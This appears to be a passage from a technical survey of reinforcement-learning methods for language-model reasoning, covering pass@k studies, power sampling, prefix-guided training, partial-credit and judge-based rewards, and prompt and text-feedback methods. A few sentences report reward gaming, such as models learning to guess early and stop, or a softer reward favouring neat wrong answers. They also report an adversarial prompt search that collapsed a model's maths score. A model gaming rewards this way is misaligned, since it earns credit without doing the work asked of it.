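Two 2026 papers took the idea further. *One Sample to Rule Them All* reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also raised scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects did better than natural ones. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* aims to reduce the number of attempts. It updates the model on a single example from each batch, chosen partly by how much its rewards vary.

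### Reliability or new ability

If training on one easy problem can double a model's scores, the model must have had much of the ability already. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of GRPO training on contest problems. The contest columns cover problems it did not train on.

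| Updates | Contest problems, 1 attempt | Contest problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning almost tripled the chance of solving a new contest problem on the first attempt, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

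Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessable problems, which left 18, and saw a similar trend. They also read the successful answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid argument from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model is weaker. The base model gives the trained model's answers high probability, but they tested this on only two problems.

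They conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and they attribute this to the prior. The prior makes the reward reachable in a space of possible texts that nobody could search blindly, but any attempt that strays far from the prior is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward.

This is roughly what the theory of coverage predicts, and it is still a large gain in sample efficiency. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the pass rate to 90%, pass@256 rises by only eight points, but the average number of attempts per success falls from 100 to about one, which is the improvement users notice most.

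Training a model on a stronger model's answers widens the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers written by R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem. DeepSeek compared this method with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. Reinforcement learning took more than 10,000 updates, or over five million attempts, while the other method used about 800,000 examples. That smaller figure doesn't include the training R1 needed before it could produce the examples.

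### Sampling differently from the base model

If the good answers are already there, a better way of drawing them might replace training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from a sharpened version of the base model, the *power distribution*:

P(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^α

Here π₀ is the base model's probability for the complete answer y to question x, and α is greater than 1. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 3% and each of 97 wrong ones 1%. With α = 4, the correct solution gets a relative weight of 81 and each wrong one a weight of 1, so the correct solution's share rises to 81/178, or 46%, without any reward.

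Computing this distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Instead, the program writes an ordinary answer, cuts it at some point, and has a model rewrite everything after the cut. In the simplest version, the base model does the rewriting, and the program keeps the new ending with probability

min(1, (p_new / p_old)^(α − 1))

where p is the base model's probability for each ending. The exponent is α − 1 because the proposed endings already follow the base model's probabilities once. The program then repeats the process from another cut. Karan and Du report that single answers produced in this way are about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes more accurate. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) refines the procedure by cutting where the model was most uncertain about its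 next token, instead of at random.

The result weakens the case that a higher score on a single attempt proves a new ability, because sharpening adds no knowledge. Sharpening is a limited substitute for training, though. If the 3% answer in the example were wrong, sharpening would make that mistake fifteen times as common. It also has to repeat the rewriting for every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training.

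### Problems the base model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues. It attributes the falling pass@256 to *overtraining*, meaning continued updates on problems that the model already solves, and argues that average pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training. This does not necessarily show learning, because a base model with a pass rate of 0.2% fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time and could solve the problem on a second test without any training. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, restricting the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while restricting them to problems with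 more successes could lower it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models reach long solutions by becoming more reliable at the steps they already know. On the fifty-step task from the theory section, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% increases the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from about 0.4% to 73%. The model can now usually solve a problem that was practically unsolvable, without having learned any new kind of step. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call this a new skill.

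Combining skills is a stricter test of a new ability. In the maths experiments of *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but failed in almost all cases when a problem required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, it did not help, even though the model had all the separate skills.

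*Select and Improve* notes that its findings conflict with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Qu's experiments with strings of digits suggest one way to reconcile the two results. Without worked examples, a model in those experiments learned to combine operations only if it already did so occasionally by chance.

Training on combined problems can also help models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights also improved. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also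 improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, allows a finer test because each solution has a shape that shows which intermediate results are used to compute others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training carried over to longer problems and to shapes the model had not practised, though some lopsided shapes remained difficult. Reinforcement learning seems good at extending combinations that a model already produces sometimes, but poor at getting it to produce new ones.

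Studies of the networks' internals disagree on this question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose scores for reasoning were near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as newly built. A low early score may only mean that the model rarely used a feature for reasoning, so it is weak evidence that the feature did not exist.

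### Tasks that text covers thinly

Maths and code make up a large part of the pretraining text, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Three were artificial: a one-step choice between two gambles, Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses slippery ice. The fourth, WebShop, simulates an online shop. A standard run made 128 attempts per update for 100 to 200 updates, for a total of at most about 26,000 attempts of up to ten moves each.

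On WebShop, the model earned high rewards from the start and improved quickly, which *RAGEN* attributes to what the model already knew from text. But the WebShop model had 3 billion weights, while the one used for the artificial tasks had half a billion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that knowledge.

On the gambles and Sokoban, scores rose at first and then collapsed. The model's replies, initially varied, narrowed to a few fixed phrases, and the size of the updates jumped suddenly at the point after which training did not recover. An earlier warning sign was that attempts from the same starting position began to earn nearly the same reward. To prevent the collapse, the researchers kept only the starting positions with the most varied rewards, which give GRPO the most to compare. In Frozen Lake under PPO, discarding half of the positions this way prevented the collapse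 entirely.

Final results were still modest. In one set of Sokoban runs, success rose from 12% with one move per reply to 34% with up to six, then fell to 22% with seven. On larger levels, it never passed 7%. The model's written reasoning also shrank, from 307 to 90 tokens per reply over 200 updates in Sokoban, and versions that skipped the reasoning did about as well. The researchers suspect that a reward for the final result cannot distinguish good reasoning from lucky moves, since some successful attempts came with incoherent explanations.

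Training on chess produced a more dramatic failure. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) includes an answer from Llama 3.1 8B after training with sparse rewards. The answer starts with a remark about controlling the board and the bishops, then turns into unrelated words. One answer doesn't show how often this happened, and the move may not have been bad, since the model trained on the sail problem wrote gibberish around a correct calculation. A plausible cause is that the model knew too little chess to earn the reward regularly, so the updates mostly amplified noise.

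*ChessArena* (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights on conversations about chess rules and tactics, then on selected games, before applying GRPO. This order relies on worked examples to supply the missing prior, which agrees with the experiments on combining skills.

### Comparing one base model with another

Studies of full-size models show what reinforcement learning can achieve from a particular starting point, but reveal little about which part of it mattered. The table gives AIME 2024 scores that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* collected for models trained directly from a base model.

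| Base model | Training run | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zero | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SRPO | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | VAPO | 60.4% |

The two runs on the same 7-billion-weight model differ by 7 points, and the three runs on the 32-billion-weight model differ by up to 13, so the training recipe matters a lot. A 7-billion-weight model from another developer beat two of the three 32-billion-weight models. It differs from Qwen in its pretraining text, architecture and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear from the scores which of these explains its result.

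Some reported gains also did not hold up when re-tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several reinforcement-learning variants of a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Only one variant was reliably better than the original model across the tests. Another variant's improvement disappeared, though its developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%. Some variants gained on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025, which suggests tuning to the older test.

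Pretraining text is the hardest factor to assess. DeepSeek discloses that its web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have indirectly learned some of their reasoning. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or solution, but it acknowledges that paraphrases could survive. For one experiment it chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and so could not have learned from such a model's answers. Most developers disclose much less that outsiders can check.

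The cleanest way to measure what pretraining saves would be to repeat the same training from random initial weights. That run would be pointless for maths in ordinary language, because picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given three-token answer once in 10^15 attempts, and R1-Zero's whole run had 5.3 million. The control is practical for Sokoban, because the player has only four moves and small networks have learned the game from scratch, given a billion steps. The *RAGEN* models made at most about 256,000 moves in a standard run. The main experiments don't include a randomly initialised network trained on the same levels with the same budget, so the results do not show how many moves the language model's prior saved, or whether it saved any.

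## Training on problems the model almost never solves

R1-Zero started from a pass rate of 15.6% on its main test, so GRPO had plenty of successes to reinforce. Smaller models often have far fewer. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, made 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a common maths training set, and failed every attempt on more than half of them. Many training recipes discard such problems.

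They then trained the model on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, and tried three common ways to make a policy explore. An entropy bonus made token choices increasingly random until the run could not recover. Letting rare successes move the weights further had a similar effect. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts lowered the number of problems solved, since that reward is still zero when all k attempts fail. None of the three solved more problems than plain GRPO.

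Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, also hurt. Training with plain GRPO on 256 hard problems alone raised the pass rate on them from 0.57% to 13.55%. With 1,000 easy problems added, that pass rate reached only 2.24%. Part of the drop may be dilution, because the hard problems then made up a fifth of the mixture. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to *ray interference*, in which updates favour problems that already earn reward and stall progress on the others. In a test that paired one hard problem with one easy problem, the model learned the hard one more slowly than it did alone if the easy one was unrelated, and slightly faster if the two were closely related.

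The starting pass rate of 0.57% is about one success in 175 attempts, and a problem with exactly that rate has a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Many of the "never solved" problems were therefore ones the model could solve on rare attempts, and plain GRPO can learn from those successes if it runs long enough. The remedies below make full or partial success more frequent, and nearly all of them need extra knowledge.

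### Starting closer to the answer

One remedy is to let another policy do the first part of the task. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, a guide policy acts for the first h steps and the learner takes over for the rest. The guide can come from recordings, earlier training or hand-written rules. At first h covers the whole task, and it shrinks each time the two policies together reach a set level of performance. The agent that Mhammedi and Cohan trained on Montezuma's Revenge also learned its route from the end backwards, but it restarted from saved positions. In the jump-start method, the guide plays its way to the handover point, so the method also suits robots.

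Suppose the guide can make all ten picks in the puzzle correctly. At first the guide makes the first nine picks and the learner makes only the tenth, which it gets right within four attempts. The learner then takes over from the ninth pick, and so on back to the first, for at most forty attempts in total. This works even if the puzzle gives no feedback between picks, in which case every learner without a guide needs exponentially many attempts.

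The guide doesn't have to choose well at the handover point, but it has to get there. The theorem uses a number C, the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the guide visit any useful state. With a simple learner that explores at random, the shortfall after T samples is at most of order

C H^(5/2) S^(1/2) A / T^(1/2)

where H, S and A are again the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. The number of samples needed then grows with the fifth power of the horizon instead of exponentially, provided that C stays small. A guide that picks the right option 80% of the time is still on the path at the tenth step in only 13% of attempts, so C is about 7.5. For forty steps C is about 6,000, and the exponential has come back inside C. A known correct solution has a C of 1, which makes it a much better guide than a fairly good policy.

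This method suits language models because they can continue from any partial solution. POPE takes a human-written solution to a hard problem and tests opening sections of several evenly spaced lengths. It keeps the shortest one from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, it takes a random opening section shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt contains the problem, the partial solution and an instruction to continue it. The training set includes each of these problems both with and without the partial solution, and the updates never train the model to write the human-written text.

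The table gives pass rates after training, with HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, as the test on new problems.

| Training problems | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
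| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Hard with guidance, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

Guidance helped most when easy problems were crowding out the hard ones. With hard problems alone, it raised single-attempt accuracy by only two points, but raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by nearly ten. Guidance showed no benefit on AIME 2025, an easier contest, where the model trained with guidance and easy problems scored 62.0% and the one trained with easy problems only scored 61.9%.

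The model gets no prefix at test time, so the skill has to carry over to the bare problem. Qu and colleagues suggest that it does because reasoning models revisit earlier steps, so in a guided attempt the model also practises positions near the start, which it could reach unguided. To check this, they told the model to continue without restating or recomputing anything in the partial solution. It did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones, as expected if they are right.

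POPE's extra knowledge comes from a written solution to each hard problem, part of which the model gets as a starting point. Training the model to imitate the same solutions worked far worse, leaving the pass rate on the hard problems at 2.0% and cutting the AIME 2025 score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions look very different from the model's own reasoning, and copying them seems to disrupt that reasoning. POPE can still fail if the model lacks the knowledge to continue from the partial solution, and its developers think such problems may require training on the solution directly.

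### Solutions the model found by luck

PrefixRL uses the model's own solutions instead of human ones. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama 3.1 8B had failed 512 times each, and kept sampling until the model had solved each one once. This took more than half a million attempts before training began. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through, then trained the model to continue from these 3,000 partial solutions and to solve the 1,000 original problems from the start.

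PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the best alternative with about half the compute, including the compute used for the search. That alternative was to imitate the rare correct solutions and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final accuracy on the training problems was also more than 45 points higher. On AIME 2025, it raised the Llama model's score from 38.2% to 61.3%.

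Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy that is best on the mixture of shortened and original problems is also best on the originals, if the solutions are correct and some setting of the weights can produce them all. They also construct a case in which ordinary training needs exponentially many samples, while PrefixRL needs only polynomially many. As in the argument for the lock, the learner first masters the problems that come with the longest beginnings of a solution.

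The theory does not explain the most surprising result, which is that training only on shortened problems, where the model continues from a borrowed beginning, also raised accuracy on the full problems. Accuracy rose more slowly when every beginning was very long. To look for the reason, the study tracked which strategies the model mentioned. For one problem, most of the borrowed beginnings used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first so did almost 90% of the model's continuations. Training steadily reduced that share and increased the use of a different strategy that had appeared in fewer than 2% of answers. Answers to the full problem changed in the same way, which suggests that the two versions of a problem share internal representations and that the transfer involves more than joining a learned ending to a new beginning. This evidence comes from two problems, and it is compatible with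 the account in *POPE*, since both effects could operate at once.

PrefixRL finds correct solutions by sampling the model repeatedly instead of using written ones, so it can't start on a problem that the model never solves. One way around this is to use the beginnings of another model's solutions, and those from Qwen3-4B worked about as well. The checker tests only final answers, so some of the successes found after more than 512 failures are probably lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. The model can abandon a strategy it was given, which should limit the damage, but the proof assumes that the solutions are correct.

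### Rewarding progress along a known solution

A partial solution in the prompt gives away some of the work. Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues derived from their analysis of signal and noise, keeps the solution hidden and uses it only for scoring:

1. A language model, or a program if the task allows it, breaks a reference solution into n *reasoning points*. These are intermediate results, such as a lemma or the value of an unknown, and the last one is the final answer.
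2. The learner attempts the problem without seeing the points, and the training program cuts the attempt into segments.
3. After each segment, a judge counts how many points the attempt has reached so far. Call this count φ.
4. The segment earns the increase in the count, φ(now) − φ(before), and only the tokens in that segment get the credit.

As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate counts cancel, so the rewards over an attempt add up to the final value of φ. An attempt that breaks down two-thirds of the way through gets about two-thirds of the reward, and the segments after the breakdown get none.

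Counting points this way could mislead the learner. Suppose the reference solution has four intermediate results and an answer. An attempt that derives all four results but never answers would earn 4, while one that takes a shortcut straight to the answer would earn only 1. The method therefore treats a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Every point leads to the answer, so an attempt that reaches the answer gets all 5, whatever route it took. Only attempts that reach the answer can earn the maximum. If some policy can always reach it, the policies that maximise the points are exactly those that maximise the outcome reward.

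That condition is strict. Suppose no policy can solve the problem every time. One policy always derives the four intermediate results but never finishes, for an average of 4 points. Another reaches the answer 60% of the time and otherwise gets nowhere, for an average of 3 points. The first policy earns more points, although the second has the higher outcome reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting the partial credit at the end of a failed attempt, whereas point matching does not subtract it.

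Fu and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Infinite's adjustable word problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 400 million training tokens per method. The table gives success rates by problem length.

| Training signal | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process reward for logical correctness | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
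| Reward for making the reference solution more likely | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Imitating itself with the solution in view | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Crediting each segment separately helped only on the longer problems. At length 8, the plain outcome reward did as well as segment-by-segment point matching, and a different use of the reference solution did best. At length 16, the outcome reward nearly stopped working, while point matching reached 41.5%. At length 24, both were weak, though point matching still scored about twice as high.

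The ordinary process reward performed worse than the outcome reward at every length. It also relied on a Gemini model from Google as the judge, but the model checked whether each segment was logically consistent. Fu and colleagues argue that logical correctness may not track success, since a model can write many true statements that bring it no closer to the answer. The points avoid this problem by measuring progress through a solution that is known to work.

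The program that generates each GSM-Infinite problem also supplies the exact solution route. For contest maths, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reference solutions, and the results were mixed. On the training problems, point matching reached 25.8% against 20.3% for GRPO. On AIME 2025 it scored 53.5% against GRPO's 56.0%, a gap of less than one problem in thirty, and on HMMT it scored 37.9% against 35.4%. The process reward, which did badly on GSM-Infinite, scored 54.2% on AIME and 36.7% on HMMT, so the choice of partial credit made little difference on these contests.

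Point matching had a clearer lead on problems that the base model had never solved in 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens, beating both plain GRPO and POPE, the strongest alternative. However, POPE as described in that comparison has the model continue the partial solution without restating it. Qu and colleagues had found that this instruction weakens transfer to unguided problems, so the test may have understated how well POPE can work.

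The same experiment showed how partial credit can go wrong. Models trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens later did as well as or better than models trained with 8,000 when both were allowed 16,000. With 8,000 tokens, the model could occasionally reach an answer, and it learned to guess early and stop. With 4,000, it never reached the answer, so all its rewards came from intermediate results and it had no incentive to guess early.

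The method also depends on the judge and the wording of its prompt. Fu and colleagues showed the model longer and longer beginnings of the reference solution and measured how often it could finish from each. A good judge should give more points to beginnings that are easier to finish from. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the model's success rates was 0.86 with their prompt and 0.77 with a standard grading prompt.

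### A judge with the solution in hand

A judge doesn't have to be stronger than the learner if it can see the answer. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a copy of the base model. It compares each attempt with a reference solution that the learner doesn't see and gives a score from 1 to 5, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. One version uses this score as the reward for the whole attempt. The other scores the attempt after each section and rewards that section with the change in score.

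In this second version, the first section has no earlier score to compare with, so its advantage is its own score minus the final one. It therefore gets a negative signal whenever the attempt's final score is higher. The advantages of all sections add up to zero, so the method can teach the model which parts of an attempt made progress, but can't directly teach it that one attempt was better than another.

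ExpRL uses these scores only for a first stage of 230 updates, followed by 500 updates of ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward. Mistakes by the judge can therefore affect the second stage's starting point but not its objective. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each of the training problems 64 times in a row. The table compares scores after both stages.

| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
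| No training at either stage | 46.5% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 26.6% | 30.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% |
| Imitating itself with the solution in view | 55.6% | 58.4% | 46.1% |
| ExpRL, whole attempts | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% |
| ExpRL, section by section | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% |

The two versions of ExpRL performed about equally well, so the gain here came more from having a graded score at all than from assigning credit precisely.

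Xiang and colleagues also measured how much the judge relied on the reference. They averaged how often it gave wrong attempts high scores and how often it gave right attempts low ones. On maths, the 4-billion-weight judge had an error rate of 18% with the correct solution, 39% with none and 50%, the same as chance, with the solution to a different problem. A judge with 0.6 billion weights did no better than chance even with the correct solution. Judges with 8 and 14 billion weights were no more accurate on maths than the one with 4 billion, so above a certain size, the reference mattered more than how big the judge was.

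With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of maths, science and code, the first stage of ExpRL beat GRPO on the maths and science averages but scored lower on a programming benchmark, at 41.9% against 55.0%. Running the code already shows reliably whether it is correct. Comparing a program with the reference is a poor measure of progress, because unfinished code may not run at all and a correct program can look nothing like the reference.

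### Partial credit for the final answer

The cheapest remedy needs only the correct answer, and gives credit for coming close to it. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question needs two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards:

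- exact match, which is 1 if the answer matches the key word for word and 0 otherwise;
- word overlap, which scores the words the answer shares with the key, from 0 to 1;
- word overlap with a floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

The test was exact match on seven question sets, six of them unlike the training set. The untrained model scored 9.2%. At the latest point that all nine runs reached, the three-run average was 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with word overlap and 30.7% with word overlap with the floor. Exact match did worst for all three random seeds, even though it was also the test metric.

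A likely reason is the small size of the groups. The model made five attempts per question, and early in training fewer than 5% of attempts were exact matches. If every question were equally hard, about four in five groups would contain no exact match, but word overlap would still rank the wrong answers in them. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how many groups had no exact match, and they point out that larger groups might fix the problem as well as a softer reward would.

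The three trained models differed mainly in how often they finished. On questions that need several facts, the model trained on exact match failed to finish 23% of its attempts, compared with 13% and 5% for the other two. When it finished after two searches, it was the most accurate of the three. Exact match gives a wrong answer and no answer the same score of zero, so training did little to make the model stop searching and answer.

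Three runs of one small model are thin evidence. Among runs allowed to reach their full length, exact match came last for only two of the three seeds, and it was still improving late in the longest run. The researchers also picked each run's best saved version by its test score. A separate study of models with 3 billion weights or more found the opposite, because its model stopped giving final answers when rewarded for word overlap. Nobody has explained why this happens in only some runs. A softer reward can also rise without the model getting more answers right. In the longest runs, the version with the floor had the highest training reward and the lowest rate of exact matches, because it rewarded neat wrong answers.

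### Feedback in words

All of these rewards reduce an attempt to a few numbers, but a failed program also produces an error message, and a grader can write a comment. If the puzzle's solver received a note naming its first wrong pick after each attempt, it would need at most 31 attempts, the same limit as with a visible dead end.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's prompt without changing its weights. It runs the current prompt on a few training examples and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback. A language model uses these to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a validation set. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that are best on at least one validation example, so that it doesn't keep refining a single prompt that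 did well early on.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on six tasks, with GRPO using 24,000 attempts on each.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing two documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
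| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |

GEPA's headline 35-fold reduction in attempts comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678 attempts. The reduction is 3- to 13-fold when all of GEPA's attempts are counted. GEPA used most of its attempts for validation and learned from only 79 to 737 of them.

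GEPA's gains were largest on tasks with conventions that can be explained in a sentence. Its prompt for HotpotQA explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed, often a related person or place that the question doesn't mention. GRPO would have to learn this from thousands of scores. GRPO did better on AIME, where the model needs greater skill that instructions can't provide.

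These tasks also began with pass rates of 27% or more, so they don't test the near-zero case. Agrawal and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment, which asked GPT-4o to write GPU programs that ran faster than a standard library's. It almost never succeeded at first, but with GEPA it did so on more than 20% of 35 tasks. GEPA improved its prompts on the same tasks it was tested on, so the result shows better search but not a skill that would carry over to other tasks.

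Learning stored in a prompt can also be fragile. GEPA, run in reverse to find instructions that hurt performance, added trivia about honey and dolphins to a harmless prompt. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

Written feedback can change the weights too. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model makes an attempt, and the program then puts the feedback into the model's input and recalculates the probability of every token in the same attempt. The advantage of a token is

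log [ π(token | question, feedback) / π(token | question) ]

If a token looks like a mistake given the feedback, its probability drops and the update discourages it. In one example, the model wrote a function to list the numbers up to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. The probability dropped for the few tokens responsible for the error, whereas GRPO would have penalized every token in the answer equally. The extra step takes little compute because the model only rereads its attempt and generates no new text.

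On competitive programming problems, this method raised Qwen3-8B's score to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. It can also learn before the model first solves a problem. On questions the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, which is a pass rate below about one in 2,100 per attempt, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

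The extra knowledge comes partly from the error message, which names the error and the input that caused it, and partly from the model, which has to understand the message. The gains were larger for larger models. More information in the input does not always help. The method listed in the earlier tables as "imitating itself with the solution in view" uses the same idea but replaces the error message with a full reference solution. It did worse than plain GRPO on the easiest GSM-Infinite problems and about as well on AIME. Xiang and colleagues found that a model that sees the solution writes very differently from one that doesn't, which makes it harder to learn from.

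A model that reads a critique may also learn to depend on it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that training on whole conversations, in which the model answers, reads a critique and tries again, improved the second answer but barely changed the first. Because users mostly want the first answer to be right, the researchers' method trains the model to give the improved second answer to the original question without seeing the critique.

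If the program compares second answers with each other, as GRPO would, a very helpful critique can remove the signal. With a 95% success rate after the critique and groups of 16, 44% of groups contain only successes, so the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first answers. If all the first answers failed and all the second ones succeeded, each second answer gets the full credit of 1. The model can then learn a lot from a problem it never solves alone, as long as the critique is good enough. If the second answers also fail, both averages are zero and the group again provides no signal. The model still learns from their other method in that case, because that method trains it to predict the critique, which contains information about the failure whether or not any answer succeeds.

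Both methods beat plain GRPO on puzzles, contest maths and creative writing, but they need a written critique of every attempt. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) applies a similar method to simulating human behavior, where no program can check the answer and the judge's comments are noisy and subjective. The method scores the first and second answers as one group, so a rewrite that the judge rates no better than the original earns no advantage over it. This protects the model from unhelpful comments but not from a judge with consistently poor judgment, because the same judge writes the comments and gives the scores.

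## Frontier models in games they have not seen

Memorisation could explain part of the evidence for language-model priors. PriorZero may have relied on a memorised walkthrough of Zork I, and Qwen's maths models had probably been trained on many of their test problems. A cleaner test would use tasks that nobody has written about. If a language model learns those quickly too, its advantage must come from something more general than facts about the task.

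In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of 135 small puzzle games, 110 of which it keeps private.

### Games without instructions

At each turn, players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. They can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until they act. The only guidance on what to do is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Players have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The only sign of success is reaching the next level, so the reward is sparse.

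*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the knowledge that its games may rely on: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". These rules remove much of what Dubey and colleagues hid from the players of their platform game, but keep the notion of an object.

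The designers also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other 134. To compare two of their own games, they checked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.
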